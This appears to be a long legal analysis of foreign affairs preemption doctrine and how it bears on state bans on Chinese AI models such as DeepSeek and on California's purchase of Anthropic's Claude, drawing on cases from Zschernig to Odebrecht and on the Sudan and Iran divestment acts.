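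## Foreign affairs limits and state bans on Chinese AI

Under foreign affairs preemption, a state can lose in court over its choice of suppliers if a judge decides that it has made foreign policy. This can happen even when the state has good business reasons and no federal statute conflicts with its choice. States that ban Chinese AI have the most reason to worry, because their bans treat a foreign country as the source of the danger.

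### Oregon's inheritance law

An Oregon resident died in 1962 without a will, and all the heirs lived in East Germany. Oregon let a foreigner living abroad inherit only if the heir's country let Americans inherit on the same terms as its own citizens, let money from estates there reach Americans at home, and would not confiscate any of the heir's Oregon inheritance. The heirs could not prove that East Germany met all three conditions, so Oregon's highest court gave them only the land, which a 1923 treaty with Germany protected.

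In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the heirs. Justice William O. Douglas held that Oregon had intruded on a field the Constitution entrusts to the president and Congress. He did not rely on any conflicting federal law, and the Justice Department had told the Court that Oregon's rule did not unduly interfere with diplomacy in this case. The Court had upheld a similar California law in 1947, when it seemed to require only a routine reading of foreign statutes.

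Douglas thought judges had done something else in the cases since then. Oregon's court had given little weight to statements by Czechoslovak officials, on the ground that communist governments did not always describe their own countries truthfully. It had accepted a certificate from the Polish ambassador after considering the U.S. government's attitude toward Poland at the time. It had turned away Bulgarian heirs because Bulgaria's national bank could refuse at whim to release money to Americans, and the Bulgarian government took up its citizens' difficulties with the State Department. A California judge, asked by a lawyer to hear argument on the law, replied that he wouldn't send any money to Russia.

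A state law may have "some incidental or indirect effect in foreign countries" without intruding on the federal government's power over foreign affairs. Oregon's inheritance law had a direct effect because a foreign heir could not collect until a probate judge had evaluated the heir's government.

### Insurance policies from the Holocaust

In 1999 California required every insurer doing business in the state to disclose the policies it had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. Legislators wanted to help Holocaust survivors collect on policies that had never paid out. President Clinton was pursuing the same goal through an agreement with Germany that set up a compensation fund and steered insurance claims to an international commission. The insurers sued. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), five justices led by Justice Souter held that the California law interfered with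 the president's conduct of foreign relations (Adler, *California's Holocaust Victim Insurance Relief Act and American Preemption Doctrine*). Four justices dissented, objecting that none of the president's agreements dealt with disclosure laws like California's.

The Court decided *Garamendi* on a conflict with a presidential policy, so Souter did not need *Zschernig*'s broader rule. In a footnote, though, he suggested when each approach might apply. If a state takes a position on foreign policy and has no serious claim to be doing a traditional state job, a court might strike down its law regardless of how much it conflicts with federal policy. If the state is acting within what Justice John Marshall Harlan had called its "traditional competence", a court might require a conflict before striking down the law, and a clearer one where the state's interest is stronger.

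California said it was regulating insurance, which states have always done. Souter didn't believe this was the law's purpose, because it covered only policies that European companies had sold to Europeans at least 55 years earlier, and those were poor evidence of whether an insurer was reliable today. Grimmett calls the scope of the decision unclear, and the word "might" in Souter's footnote is one reason.

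### The Armenian claims

The Ninth Circuit turned the footnote into a working test in *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung AG* (2012). A 2000 California law had let "Armenian Genocide" victims and their heirs sue in the state's courts over insurance policies from 1875 to 1923, and had extended the deadline for suing. Vazken Movsesian and others sued the German insurer Munich Re and two subsidiaries. A three-judge panel let the case go ahead, but eleven judges reheard it and unanimously held the law preempted. Opinio Juris' *Ninth Circuit Embraces Foreign Affairs Field Preemption* (2012) noted that the statute did not clearly conflict with any federal law. The federal government had only been reluctant, for a long time, to formally recognize the genocide for fear of offending Turkey.

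Under the Ninth Circuit's test, a state law is invalid if it has no serious claim to be addressing a traditional state responsibility and intrudes on the federal power over foreign affairs. Judges look past the law's subject to its "real purpose". California's statute dealt with insurance, but it covered one set of old policies and one group of victims, and legislators had recorded that they wanted to give those victims a fair place to sue. It intruded on foreign affairs because it applied the word "genocide" to the Ottoman Empire's conduct. Judges might also have had to decide whether a policyholder had fled to avoid persecution. The court noted that Turkey had just announced measures against France over a bill on genocide denial, and that President Obama had deliberately avoided the word in 2010.

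A challenger has to satisfy both parts of the test, which helps a state buying equipment for its own offices. The Ninth Circuit also called the doctrine "rarely invoked" and declined to say how a judge should determine a law's real purpose when it isn't clear from the law's scope or the legislature's findings. A state that writes down its security reasons and makes its rule no broader than they justify will be hard to defeat on this ground.

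### Pennsylvania steel

Pennsylvania requires suppliers on public works projects to use American steel. Several Pennsylvania towns had bought a water disinfection system made by Trojan Technologies, a Canadian company. After the state attorney general asked for proof that the steel in it was American, Trojan sued, arguing among other things that Pennsylvania was interfering in foreign affairs. The Third Circuit ruled against Trojan in *Trojan Technologies, Inc. v. Commonwealth of Pennsylvania* (1990).

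The judges compared the steel law with Oregon's inheritance law and found none of the same dangers. The steel law applied to steel from every foreign country, so officials had no reason to comment on a foreign regime. Nothing in the record suggested that Pennsylvania enforced it selectively. Other governments might well complain about such laws in trade talks, but the judges did not think that possibility was enough to strike the law down. Congress knew about state preferences for American goods and had left them alone while it bargained for concessions abroad, so striking the law down would have changed federal trade policy instead of protecting it. The federal government filed a brief supporting Pennsylvania. The Supreme Court asked for the government's views again, received them in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief For The United States As Amicus Curiae*, and then declined to take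 the case. The Third Circuit upheld the law again in 2012, according to FindLaw's *Mabey Bridge & Shore, Inc. v. Schoch* (2012).

Courts have disagreed about preferences for American goods. A California appeals court struck one down on foreign affairs grounds in 1969, while New Jersey's highest court upheld one in 1977.

Another Pennsylvania law requires judges to evaluate a foreign government's conduct, which the steel rule avoids. Under a 1968 statute, a state court can determine that a foreign country discriminates against Pennsylvania steel or aluminum, and public agencies must then stop using that country's products. Wheatland Tube, a steel company, sought such a finding against Mexico. *Pa. Gov't Barred From Buying, Using Mexican Steel* (D'Annunzio, 2025) reports that the court agreed in November 2025 and barred state agencies from buying or using various Mexican steel products. *Pennsylvania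 Court Finds Mexican Government Guilty of "Discrimination" Due To Its Subsidies* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2025) attributes the finding to Mexico's subsidies. The similarity to the Oregon case may be a problem for Pennsylvania, since a state court has again examined a foreign government's conduct and penalized its nationals for it. Pennsylvania could reply that a subsidy is easier to establish than whether a dictatorship respects property rights, and that the court examined Mexico's trade practices, not the character of the Mexican state.

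### What the states have banned

The first state restrictions on Chinese AI came within weeks of DeepSeek's release. On January 31, 2025, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas barred the DeepSeek app from government-issued devices, along with several Chinese-linked social media and stock-trading apps. On February 10, Governor Kathy Hochul barred it from the devices and networks that New York's state technology office manages. A day later, Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia issued an order barring it from state devices and state-run networks. That spring, Kansas legislators passed a broader law that covers DeepSeek and other AI models controlled by certain foreign governments.

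All these rules govern public equipment and networks, so a Texan may use DeepSeek at home and a Virginia company may build a product on it. Federal law did not require any of the bans. In March 2025, 21 state attorneys general urged Congress to pass a similar rule for federal devices.

Deeks and Eichensehr reviewed the litigation over state measures against China and Russia up to October 2025 and described no challenge to a DeepSeek ban. That is unsurprising, because few people have much to sue over. State employees can still use the app on their personal phones, and DeepSeek doesn't charge for it. The closest case is the academics' free speech suit over TikTok on Texas government devices, which they lost. A state that barred Chinese AI from its contracts would affect potential plaintiffs with more at stake, such as an American software company that had built its product on a Chinese model.

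### How a ban on Chinese AI would fare

If such a company sued, the state's best evidence would be its reason for the ban. Officials and security experts worried that DeepSeek would expose Americans' data, and state computers hold tax returns, medical files and police records. Deciding which software may run on those computers is a traditional state responsibility, so under Souter's footnote the company would need to show a clear conflict with federal policy.

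It is hard to find a conflict between state bans on Chinese AI and federal policy at present. Congress has not given Chinese AI companies a right to sell to state governments, and federal officials have voiced the same concerns as the states. Massachusetts lost in *Crosby* even though it shared Washington's goal, but in that case Congress had decided how much pressure to put on Burma. It has made no comparable decision about which AI models state offices may use.

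A president could create a conflict through an agreement with a foreign government, which *Garamendi* shows can displace state law without a new act of Congress. If Washington and Beijing settled a trade dispute by promising Chinese AI companies fair treatment from American public buyers, a state ban would be vulnerable to preemption. Much would depend on the wording of the promise. Trojan relied on a 1979 international agreement on government procurement and on the 1988 trade agreement with Canada, but both listed only 54 federal agencies, and the Third Circuit took the omission of the states as a sign that they remained free to set their own purchasing rules.

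A state ban's main weakness is that it singles out China. Pennsylvania's steel rule was safe largely because it treated all foreign steel alike, and a rule against Chinese AI lacks that protection. Deeks and Eichensehr suggest that judges should ask whether a harm could come from any country. If it could, and the state has picked out one or two, the security reason may be a pretext. For DeepSeek, the state could answer that the risk is particular to China because Chinese law obliges companies to help the country's intelligence services. This answer helps show that the ban's purpose is security, but it creates a smaller problem. An official who decides that a Chinese company could not refuse a request from Beijing is judging how law works under an authoritarian government, as Oregon's judges did. However, a single judgment in a statute, based on published Chinese law, differs greatly from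 a court weighing an ambassador's honesty in case after case.

States can reduce that exposure by borrowing a federal list, as some have in laws on Chinese-made drones. Tennessee bars its agencies from buying drones made by the manufacturers covered in a 2018 federal statute, so officials only have to look up a name. Arkansas's law covers companies on a federal trade blacklist or based in China or Russia, but it also covers any company under the influence or control of either government. State officials there may have to decide how much influence the Chinese government has over a company that denies it, and a foreign embassy might try to sway the decision. An AI ban that covers every model a foreign government "controls" raises the same difficulty.

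The justification for a ban also depends on the product. When an employee types into DeepSeek's app, the text goes to the company's servers in China. But DeepSeek also publishes its models for download, and a copy running on a state's own server sends the company nothing. A ban that covers downloaded copies needs a different justification, such as the concern that the developer trained the model to write insecure code or to slant its answers about China. Both concerns are reasonable, but a state that raised them only about Chinese models, and ran other downloaded models without testing them, would help a challenger argue that its real purpose was to express disapproval of Beijing.

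A state could refuse to buy a chatbot that runs on a Chinese model, but refusing to buy office furniture from a company whose marketing staff use DeepSeek would be close to what Massachusetts did with its Burma list. A harder case is a contractor that keeps state data on its own computers and uses a Chinese AI tool on them. In that case, a restriction protects the state's records as long as it covers the systems that hold them.

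Bans often cover cities, counties and school districts as well as state agencies. Trojan argued that Pennsylvania was regulating its towns rather than buying goods itself. It relied on a 1984 Seventh Circuit decision that struck down an Illinois rule requiring local governments' contractors to hire Illinois workers. The Third Circuit disagreed with that decision, reasoning that towns get their powers from the state, so the state may limit what they buy just as it limits what its own departments buy. A state in the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, has less assurance that it can extend a vendor ban to its cities.

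### Montana's TikTok ban

In May 2023, Montana passed a law that went beyond state-owned devices. It barred TikTok from operating anywhere in the state and app stores from offering it there, starting in January 2024. TikTok and a group of its users sued. In *Alario v. Knudsen*, a federal judge blocked the law in November 2023, finding that the challengers were likely to win on several grounds.

Montana presented the law as consumer protection, an area where states have long had wide power, but the judge described a "pervasive undertone of anti-Chinese sentiment" in the state's case and the law. Applying *Movsesian*, which binds federal judges in Montana, he concluded that the state was trying to set its own foreign policy. He also found that the ban conflicted with federal law. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a federal panel that reviews foreign ownership of American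 businesses for security risks, was then negotiating with TikTok's Chinese parent, and a state ban would have interfered with those talks. The judge found that the law probably violated the First Amendment and the Commerce Clause as well, but he rejected the argument that the president's emergency economic powers preempted it.

A rule for state devices avoids most of this. It doesn't restrict private users or app stores, so it has little effect on speech. The federal committee could still negotiate any settlement with a Chinese company while Texas kept the company's app off its own phones. The state could also defend the rule's purpose much more easily, because its own records are at stake. A state that barred its residents and private businesses from using DeepSeek would invite the same claims that Montana faced, and many of them would probably succeed.

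Montana appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which docketed the case in January 2024 and still had it in October 2025. In the meantime, the Supreme Court upheld Congress's sale-or-ban law for TikTok against a free speech challenge in January 2025. The Trump administration declined to enforce the federal ban and later determined that TikTok was going through a sale that met the law's terms. Montana's ban becomes void if a company from outside a list of adversary countries acquires TikTok, so a completed sale may leave the appeals court with nothing to decide. The ruling would then remain one trial judge's preliminary view.

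In 2023, a federal judge in Florida was more sympathetic to a state security law, refusing to block Florida's restrictions on land purchases by people domiciled in China and several other countries. The judge reasoned that the law was aimed at security rather than at pressuring foreign governments, and that states have long regulated land ownership by foreigners. In February 2024, an appeals court temporarily blocked the law for the people suing, but on the narrower ground that the federal system for reviewing foreign investment probably preempted it. Neither court ruled that states may not consider security.

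### When the excluded vendor is American

Foreign affairs preemption is a very weak argument against a looser state rule about Anthropic. California's agreement to buy Claude neither expresses a view about a foreign country nor requires anyone to judge one, and no foreign government has a grievance about it. Under *Movsesian*, the state would have good arguments that buying software for its own offices is a traditional state responsibility and that the purchase does not touch foreign relations.

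Federal lawyers could try to invoke the war power. In *Von Saher v. Norton Simon Museum* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that California had intruded on the federal power to make and resolve war by giving Holocaust victims and their heirs extra time to sue for art looted by the Nazis. The extra time amounted to a state remedy for wartime wrongs. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic partly concerned the use of Claude in an overseas operation, but California has offered no remedy for anything the military did.

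Souter's opinion in *Garamendi* let a president's policy displace state law to protect the president's dealings with foreign governments. Trump's order of February 27 was also a presidential policy, but it told federal agencies which American supplier to avoid. If every presidential instruction about purchasing could override state law, the limits that Congress wrote into the procurement statutes would mean little. The Supreme Court's refusal in *Hencely* to let a wartime setting by itself override state law also weighs against such a broad rule.

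The legal position changes if the designated vendor is foreign, and section 2 of Newsom's order covers foreign companies too. If the Pentagon designated a Chinese AI company on the ground that Beijing could direct it, and California's security officer had to decide whether the designation was improper, the company might submit statements from Chinese officials that it was independent. The officer would have to decide whether to believe them, very much as Oregon's judges did with the Czechoslovak and Polish statements. A published finding that Washington had misjudged China would make American diplomats' work harder and might help China's diplomats.

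California could still say it was choosing its own software. A purely technical review would keep that claim credible, because the officer would check where the product sends data and who can alter it, and would leave Beijing's intentions to the federal government. The certifications in section 1 call for the same caution, since asking how a foreign police force uses a model could put a California official in the position of judging that country's police.

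### How broadly courts should rule

Judges can often strike down a state law on any of several grounds, and Deeks and Eichensehr urge them to choose the narrowest. A ruling that Montana entered a field reserved to the federal government would cast doubt on every state measure against a foreign security threat, including ones that Congress would welcome, whereas a ruling that Montana's ban conflicts with one federal negotiation would invalidate only that ban. Deeks and Eichensehr therefore prefer rulings based on a conflict with a particular federal statute, and would leave the *Zschernig* doctrine for last. They doubt that courts should ever use it against laws that rest on a state's traditional power to protect its residents.

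They criticize *Alario* on this ground, because the conflict with the federal investment committee was enough to decide the preemption claim. They prefer the approach in the Kyocera ruling against New Jersey, where the judge relied on the federal sanctions alone and declined to decide whether the state had also intruded on foreign affairs generally.

Deeks and Eichensehr argue that these broad rulings could cut off the benefits of letting states act on security. They also rely on the standard rule that courts should not decide a constitutional question when a statute or treaty will settle the case. Harlan made this second argument in *Zschernig*. He would have read the 1923 treaty more generously, as the Justice Department had asked, and given the East German heirs the whole estate without turning to the Constitution. Deeks and Eichensehr add that the Constitution gives states some part in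 defense, since they train the militia and may fight if invaded, but almost no role in diplomacy.

Deeks and Eichensehr's approach still requires judges to form some view of foreign policy, because judges must decide how much a state law interferes with it. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor whose work they discuss, also wants courts to rule narrowly but would forbid judges to weigh foreign policy consequences for themselves. Deeks and Eichensehr think some weighing is unavoidable when Congress has been unclear. They want courts to give respectful attention to briefs from the president, Congress and the state, and to give more weight to concrete evidence of harm than to general warnings.

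The argument for exclusive federal power over foreign affairs goes back to James Madison, who wrote that if Americans were to be one nation in any respect, it ought to be in respect to other nations. A foreign government offended by an Oregon law may retaliate against the whole country, including people who have no vote in Oregon. In *Zschernig*, Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice William Brennan, went further than Douglas. He considered it irrelevant that the Justice Department did not object to Oregon's law, because the division of power between states and nation could not change with "the shifting winds at the State Department". A state law that is harmless now may later interfere with foreign policy, and the damage will be done before a court finds a conflict.

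*Movsesian* is this side's best example. Presidents had deliberately avoided the word "genocide", so there was no federal statement for California's law to contradict. A court that steps in only when state and federal policy conflict can't easily protect a policy of saying nothing. Deeks and Eichensehr would reply that the executive branch can file a brief explaining why its silence matters. That is a fair answer when the government is willing to explain itself publicly, but an administration that has kept quiet to avoid offending an ally may not want to say so in court.

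If power over foreign affairs is exclusively federal, courts may strike down state laws that the federal government is willing to accept, as the Court did in *Zschernig*. For bans on Chinese AI on state devices, that drawback seems to outweigh the benefit of exclusivity, because such a ban makes no demand on a foreign government and Congress can override it at any time. The argument for exclusivity is much stronger against a state that uses its contracts to condemn a foreign government, because the condemnation does diplomatic harm as soon as the state issues it.

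For now the answer partly depends on the state. Federal judges in California and Montana must follow the Ninth Circuit's test in *Movsesian*. Texas, New York and Virginia are in other circuits, where a judge reviewing a DeepSeek ban could draw on *Zschernig* and Souter's footnote but would not have to follow *Movsesian*.

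## State sanctions and divestment laws, and when Congress permits them

The tests for foreign affairs preemption depend heavily on how a judge views a state's motives. Congress can remove most of that uncertainty by telling states what they may do, and it has done so for Sudan and Iran. States have used public money to pressure foreign governments since the campaign against apartheid. Some refused contracts to companies that dealt with a particular country, as Massachusetts did over Burma. Others passed divestment laws, which require public funds to sell their holdings in such companies.

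### South Africa

In 1986 Baltimore told its three employee pension systems, which held about $1.2 billion, to sell their investments in companies that did business in South Africa and in banks that lent there. The trustees had two years to finish and could postpone sales for 90 days at a time if returns were poor, but they sued the city. The ban covered 120 companies in the Standard & Poor's 500, about 40 percent of the index's value. The trial judge nevertheless put the cost at about $750,000 initially and then $1.2 million a year, or a tenth of one percent of the funds.

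Maryland's highest court upheld the ordinances in *Board of Trustees of the Employees' Retirement System v. Mayor of Baltimore*, in an opinion by Eldridge (1989). Three months after Baltimore acted, Congress had passed its own sanctions, which banned new American investment in South Africa and imports of its coal and uranium. The president could ease them if the South African government moved toward ending apartheid. The trustees argued that Baltimore's inflexible rule conflicted with this "carrot and stick" approach. The trade council later made a similar argument about Burma.

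Eldridge ruled against them largely because of how Congress had treated local laws. In 1985 two senators drafted an amendment to override local measures, but Senator Edward Kennedy said they never offered it because they expected to lose. When the House passed the 1986 sanctions, it also declared in a resolution that it did not intend to limit state or local authority over financial or commercial activity involving South Africa. Congress also barred federal agencies, for 90 days, from cutting a state's funds because the state had applied an anti-apartheid law to its contracts. Eldridge reasoned that states would not need this protection if the sanctions had already invalidated those laws.

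This evidence is weaker than a statute because a resolution of one chamber is not law. Justice Scalia would presumably have ignored it, as he ignored the sponsors' speeches in *Crosby*. The 90-day limit could also mean that Congress expected local contract rules to give way afterward. But Massachusetts had no evidence this favorable to cite in 2000. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had also concluded in 1986 that certain state divestment laws were constitutional (Garcia and Garvey 2013, updating Grimmett's *State and Local Economic Sanctions*).

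The trustees' other claims failed too. Baltimore had made one general decision about South Africa, so its officials didn't have to keep judging a foreign government as Oregon's probate judges had. Eldridge also treated the city as a market participant because a shareholder has a continuing stake in a company, much like Boston's stake in the building projects it paid for.

The Maryland General Assembly's act *Montgomery County Board of Education* let the county's school board reject bids offering South African products. *Crosby* did not decide whether such rules were lawful.

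### The Illinois Sudan law

In 2005 Illinois passed a law to pressure Sudan over the killings in Darfur. The state treasurer could deposit money only in banks that required loan applicants to certify that they had no business ties to Sudan. The law also gave pension funds 18 months to divest from companies with such ties. Illinois withdrew $275 million from banks that could not or would not comply.

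The National Foreign Trade Council sued again, joined by eight municipal pension funds. In February 2007, Judge Kennelly of the federal court in Chicago blocked both halves of the law, each for different reasons, in *National Foreign Trade Council v. Giannoulias*.

The bank rule failed for the same reasons as the Massachusetts law. The president could waive federal sanctions, and had recently lifted them for southern Sudan and some other regions. A company helping to rebuild southern Sudan could therefore have federal approval and still be a "forbidden entity" in Illinois. The Illinois rule also covered foreign companies that the federal sanctions did not. Kennelly thought the pressure on banks and their customers was real, since banks were already losing deposits.

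In his view, the pension rule did not conflict with federal policy. Congress had said nothing about divestment, and the council could not show that the rule would change any company's behavior. When a pension fund sells shares to another investor, the company that issued them loses no money. A boycott by public funds might lower the price of new shares, but the council offered no evidence that any affected company planned to issue them.

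Kennelly struck down the pension rule anyway, under the Foreign Commerce Clause, because Illinois had imposed it on municipal funds, which local boards managed with money from towns and their employees. The Seventh Circuit had held in 1984 that Illinois was a regulator, not a market participant, when it told local governments whom to hire, and Kennelly had to follow that decision. He could not separate the municipal funds from the state's own without rewriting the law. He expressed no opinion on a narrower version, so a state that divests only its own funds has a better case than Illinois did. Baltimore avoided the problem because it directed only the city's own pension systems.

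Kennelly also found the Maryland ruling unpersuasive, because Eldridge had decided it before *Crosby* and *Garamendi* and had relied on a strong presumption against preemption drawn from cases that did not involve foreign affairs. But he agreed with Eldridge that divestment affects foreign policy much less than a boycott does.

### Congress permits state action on Sudan and Iran

Illinois repealed its law, and the Seventh Circuit dismissed the state's appeal as moot on November 30, 2007. A month later, the Sudan Accountability and Divestment Act authorized states to divest from companies with certain business operations in Sudan.

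Under the terms Congress set, as Garcia and Garvey summarize them, a state or local government may divest from companies that it determines are working in Sudan's energy or military equipment sectors, or that have direct investments in or trade with the Sudanese government or Sudanese entities. The state must notify each company in writing and wait 90 days before acting, which gives the company time to show that the state has made a mistake. The state must also inform the Justice Department. Congress exempted some kinds of business, including work done solely with the regional government of southern Sudan, which corrected one of the main faults in the Illinois law. No federal law or regulation preempts a measure that meets these terms.

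Baltimore later adopted a similarly cautious Sudan divestment rule. The city's pension trustees must consider whether a company has pressed Sudan's government to stop its abuses, whether the company is only doing journalism, and what selling its shares would cost the fund. They must give the company written reasons for divesting and report to the City Council every year.

By 2010, 35 states had passed laws or adopted policies on Sudan investments, and state fund managers had sold or frozen about $3.5 billion in assets since 2006. Desai (2009) pointed out in *Genocide Funding* that the trade council could still sue over other states' laws, though it had conceded that some were not as bad as Illinois's. A law that went beyond the federal terms would still be open to legal challenge.

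When President George W. Bush signed the Sudan act, he added a statement that the executive branch would interpret it consistently with exclusive federal authority over foreign relations. This left room for a future president to object to a particular state measure. But a signing statement does not change a statute, and a judge would give much more weight to the statute itself.

In 2010 Congress gave a similar permission for Iran. A state may act against companies that have invested $20 million or more in Iran's energy sector, after investigating and notifying them. Congress defined investment to include entering into or renewing a contract for goods or services, so this permission covers purchasing as well as pension funds. California passed an Iran Contracting Act the same year, which bars such companies from bidding on public contracts of $1 million or more. The California act works much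 like the Massachusetts Burma law, but Congress has approved it.

### Two Florida laws

In 2006 Florida barred its public universities from paying for travel to any country that the State Department lists as a sponsor of terrorism, a list that then included Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria. The ban covered both state money and grants that the universities managed. Professors who did research in Cuba and Iran sued. In *Faculty Senate of Florida International University v. Winn* (2010), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, ruled for the state. The court presumed that a state may decide how to spend its education money, said that only a plain conflict with federal law or policy could overcome this presumption, and found no such conflict.

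Two years later Florida barred companies doing business in Cuba from public contracts worth $1 million or more, amending a statute that already excluded certain companies active in Sudan and in Iran's petroleum sector. Congress had authorized states to act on those two countries, but not on Cuba. Governor Rick Scott wrote in his signing letter that the new restrictions could not take effect until Congress passed a law permitting them, but state lawyers still defended them in court.

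Odebrecht Construction, a Florida company that had won 35 public contracts in the state worth almost $4 billion, challenged the ban. It had never done business in Cuba, but its Brazilian parent owned other companies that were helping to expand a Cuban port. In *Odebrecht Construction, Inc. v. Secretary, Florida Department of Transportation* (Marcus, 2013), an Eleventh Circuit panel upheld a preliminary injunction against the ban because Odebrecht would probably win on preemption.

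Marcus identified three conflicts with federal law:

- Scope: federal sanctions covered American companies and their foreign subsidiaries, but not an American company whose foreign parent or sister company traded with Cuba. They also allowed sales of food, medicine and telecommunications services, while Florida penalized any commerce at all.
- Penalties: Florida could fine a company that falsely denied having Cuban business $2 million or twice the value of the contract, whichever was greater. The federal civil penalty for breaking the sanctions was at most $50,000.
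- Presidential discretion: Presidents Clinton, Bush and Obama had each loosened or tightened the Cuba sanctions. None of them could offer Cuba relief from Florida's ban, which closed a public market worth $8 billion a year.

Florida argued that *Winn* controlled the case. Marcus replied that the two laws differed in exactly the ways that *Winn* had differed from *Crosby*.

| | Travel restriction, 2006 | Cuba contracting ban, 2012 |
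|---|---|---|
| How Florida chose the country | It used the State Department's list | It named Cuba itself |
| What Florida refused to do | Pay for or administer its employees' travel | Sign large contracts with private companies |
| Whom it penalized for conduct elsewhere | Nobody, according to the court | Companies linked to business in Cuba, however remotely |
| Money involved | $125,511 in Cuba travel over several years at one research institute | A state contracting market worth $8 billion a year |
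| Foreign complaints | None in the record | Canada and Brazil protested, and the European Union raised concerns at the World Trade Organization |
| Result | Upheld | Blocked while the case continued |

The Eleventh Circuit doubted that the amount of money mattered legally, and said the lack of foreign complaints did not decide the travel case. The firmer distinctions are that Florida itself chose Cuba in 2012 and used its contracts to penalize private companies for trading there. The travel law let a professor go to Cuba on private money that the university did not handle, while under the contracting ban Odebrecht could have lost nearly all its business because of companies it did not control.

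In 2012, at the Supreme Court's request, the U.S. Department of Justice gave its view that the Eleventh Circuit had been wrong to uphold Florida's travel law, even though the law used a federal list. Federal law attached certain consequences to being on the terrorism list, such as limits on aid and arms sales, but deliberately left academic travel open. In the department's view, Florida had added a consequence that Congress had left out. The argument was strongest for federal and private grants, since Florida was blocking travel that others had offered to pay for. The Eleventh Circuit had reasoned that the state bears a cost whenever it administers a grant, but that seems a weak basis for controlling the whole grant.

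The department still advised the Court not to take the case, because the appeals courts did not disagree and no other state had a similar law. *Winn* therefore remained binding in the Eleventh Circuit. Dorf (2010), in *Can Florida Have a Foreign Policy?*, thought the result might be "just barely defensible" but found the court's reasoning unpersuasive. The most useful point for other states is that officials who borrow a federal list do not have to judge foreign governments themselves. A state can still lose if the penalty it attaches to the list conflicts with federal law.

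### Russia in 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, states quickly adopted purchasing measures, most of which followed federal sanctions. On March 4, Governor Newsom told California agencies to end contracts with anyone under economic sanctions, which he defined mainly as those the federal government had imposed over Ukraine. Americans were already barred from dealing with people and companies on the Treasury's blocked list, so the order's effect was largely to make purchasing staff check for them. A company would come off California's list when it came off the federal one.

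New Jersey did not keep to the federal lists, and it lost in court to Kyocera, which was linked to Russia only through its foreign parent, as Odebrecht was to Cuba. Congress had not given states the kind of permission on Russia that it had on Sudan and Iran. The Kyocera and Odebrecht rulings suggest that a state takes one of its greatest risks when it penalizes an American company for what its foreign affiliates do.

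### Applying these rulings to AI vendors

A state that wants to bar Chinese AI would be safest tying its rule to a federal list and lifting the ban on a vendor when federal officials remove it from that list. If the state wants to cover more vendors than the list does, it should have a security reason that concerns the product. A rule that excluded an American software company because its Japanese parent group uses DeepSeek in its Shanghai office would repeat the mistake of Florida and New Jersey, even if DeepSeek would be dangerous on a state computer.

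A state can act unlawfully even when it follows a federal finding. If a state dropped Claude just because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic, a preemption claim by the company would probably fail, since no federal law gives it a right to sell to states. Florida's professors had a stronger position because they could point to federal rules expressly allowing their travel. But Anthropic could bring a free speech claim if it had evidence that state officials were also punishing it for its public statements.

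In all these cases the state was withholding money, and its opponents argued that this put more pressure on a foreign government than Congress wanted. None involved a state buying from a vendor that federal agencies had excluded, so the rulings against state laws are weak precedents against California's agreement with Anthropic. The laws that survived don't help California much either, because the state can't claim to be following a federal list when it buys from a company on that list. *Winn* gives California some support because the judges presumed that a state controls its own spending unless there is a plain conflict with federal law. However, that decision does not bind courts in California, and it concerned a state that had chosen to spend less.

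### A permission clause for AI purchasing

Congress could settle both kinds of dispute by adapting the Sudan and Iran acts, perhaps as part of a bill on preempting state AI laws. The clause might provide that:

- A state or local government may use its own money to buy an AI product for its own systems, even if a federal agency has excluded the vendor from federal purchases.
- It may also refuse an AI product that it determines, from credible public information, would endanger its systems or data. It may not refuse a product because of whom else the vendor supplies.
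- Neither power applies to systems that a state runs for a federal agency, or to products that federal law forbids anyone to sell.
- Before refusing a product on security grounds, the state must give the vendor written reasons and 90 days to answer. It must also notify the Justice Department.
- No federal law preempts a measure that meets these terms, and the Commerce Clause does not invalidate it.

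Congress would need to mention the Commerce Clause in any authorization because Illinois's pension rule survived the preemption claim but was still struck down under that clause. Courts require unambiguous evidence that Congress meant to let states discriminate against interstate commerce, as Garcia and Garvey explain, so a statement about preemption alone might not be enough. The authorization should also say whether a state may decide for its cities and school districts, since the Seventh Circuit treats that as regulation.

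The clause would not affect other constitutional claims, so a vendor could still sue if a state refused its product in retaliation for its speech. The part letting states refuse products would probably be easier to pass, since many states already restrict DeepSeek and Congress has permitted similar refusals before. The part letting states buy from excluded vendors has no precedent in the Sudan or Iran acts. Members of Congress who regard an excluded vendor as dangerous might insist on an exception for products that federal officials have found could be used to attack federal networks through state networks.

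Congress should also decide when the permission ends. After the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the State Department wrote to governors asking them to review their Iran laws in light of the new federal policy. The department could only ask, because Congress's permission was still in force. AI products change much faster than oil investments, and a security finding about one version of a model may be wrong about the next. Congress could make a state's refusal to buy a product lapse after two years unless officials had tested the current version.

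## Telecom equipment bans and conditions on federal money

Congress has already used grant conditions to influence state purchases of Chinese telecom and camera equipment. Since August 2020, states have been barred from buying Huawei routers with federal grants, though they can still use other funds. That rule is the closest working precedent for a federal condition on AI vendors because it turned a federal security judgment about particular suppliers into a limit on state spending.

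### Section 889

Section 889 of the 2019 defense act became law in August 2018. It names five Chinese companies: Huawei and ZTE, which make phones and network equipment; Hikvision and Dahua, which make surveillance cameras; and Hytera, which makes two-way radios. Lawmakers feared that Beijing could spy through these products.

The public evidence was mixed. *Banned in D.C.* (Corrigan, Fontanez and Kratsios, 2022), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites a years-long theft of data from the African Union's headquarters that involved Huawei equipment. Researchers have also found security flaws in several of the companies' products, but it is unclear whether the Chinese government ordered them or they were ordinary bugs.

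Congress wrote separate rules for federal agencies, federal contractors, and recipients of federal grants and loans. Agencies may not buy the equipment or a system that depends on it. For Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera, the ban covers equipment used for purposes such as public safety, guarding government buildings and monitoring critical infrastructure. The defense secretary may add telecom or video products from other companies with ties to the Chinese government. However, Corrigan and colleagues point out that Congress gave officials no way to take a company off the list.

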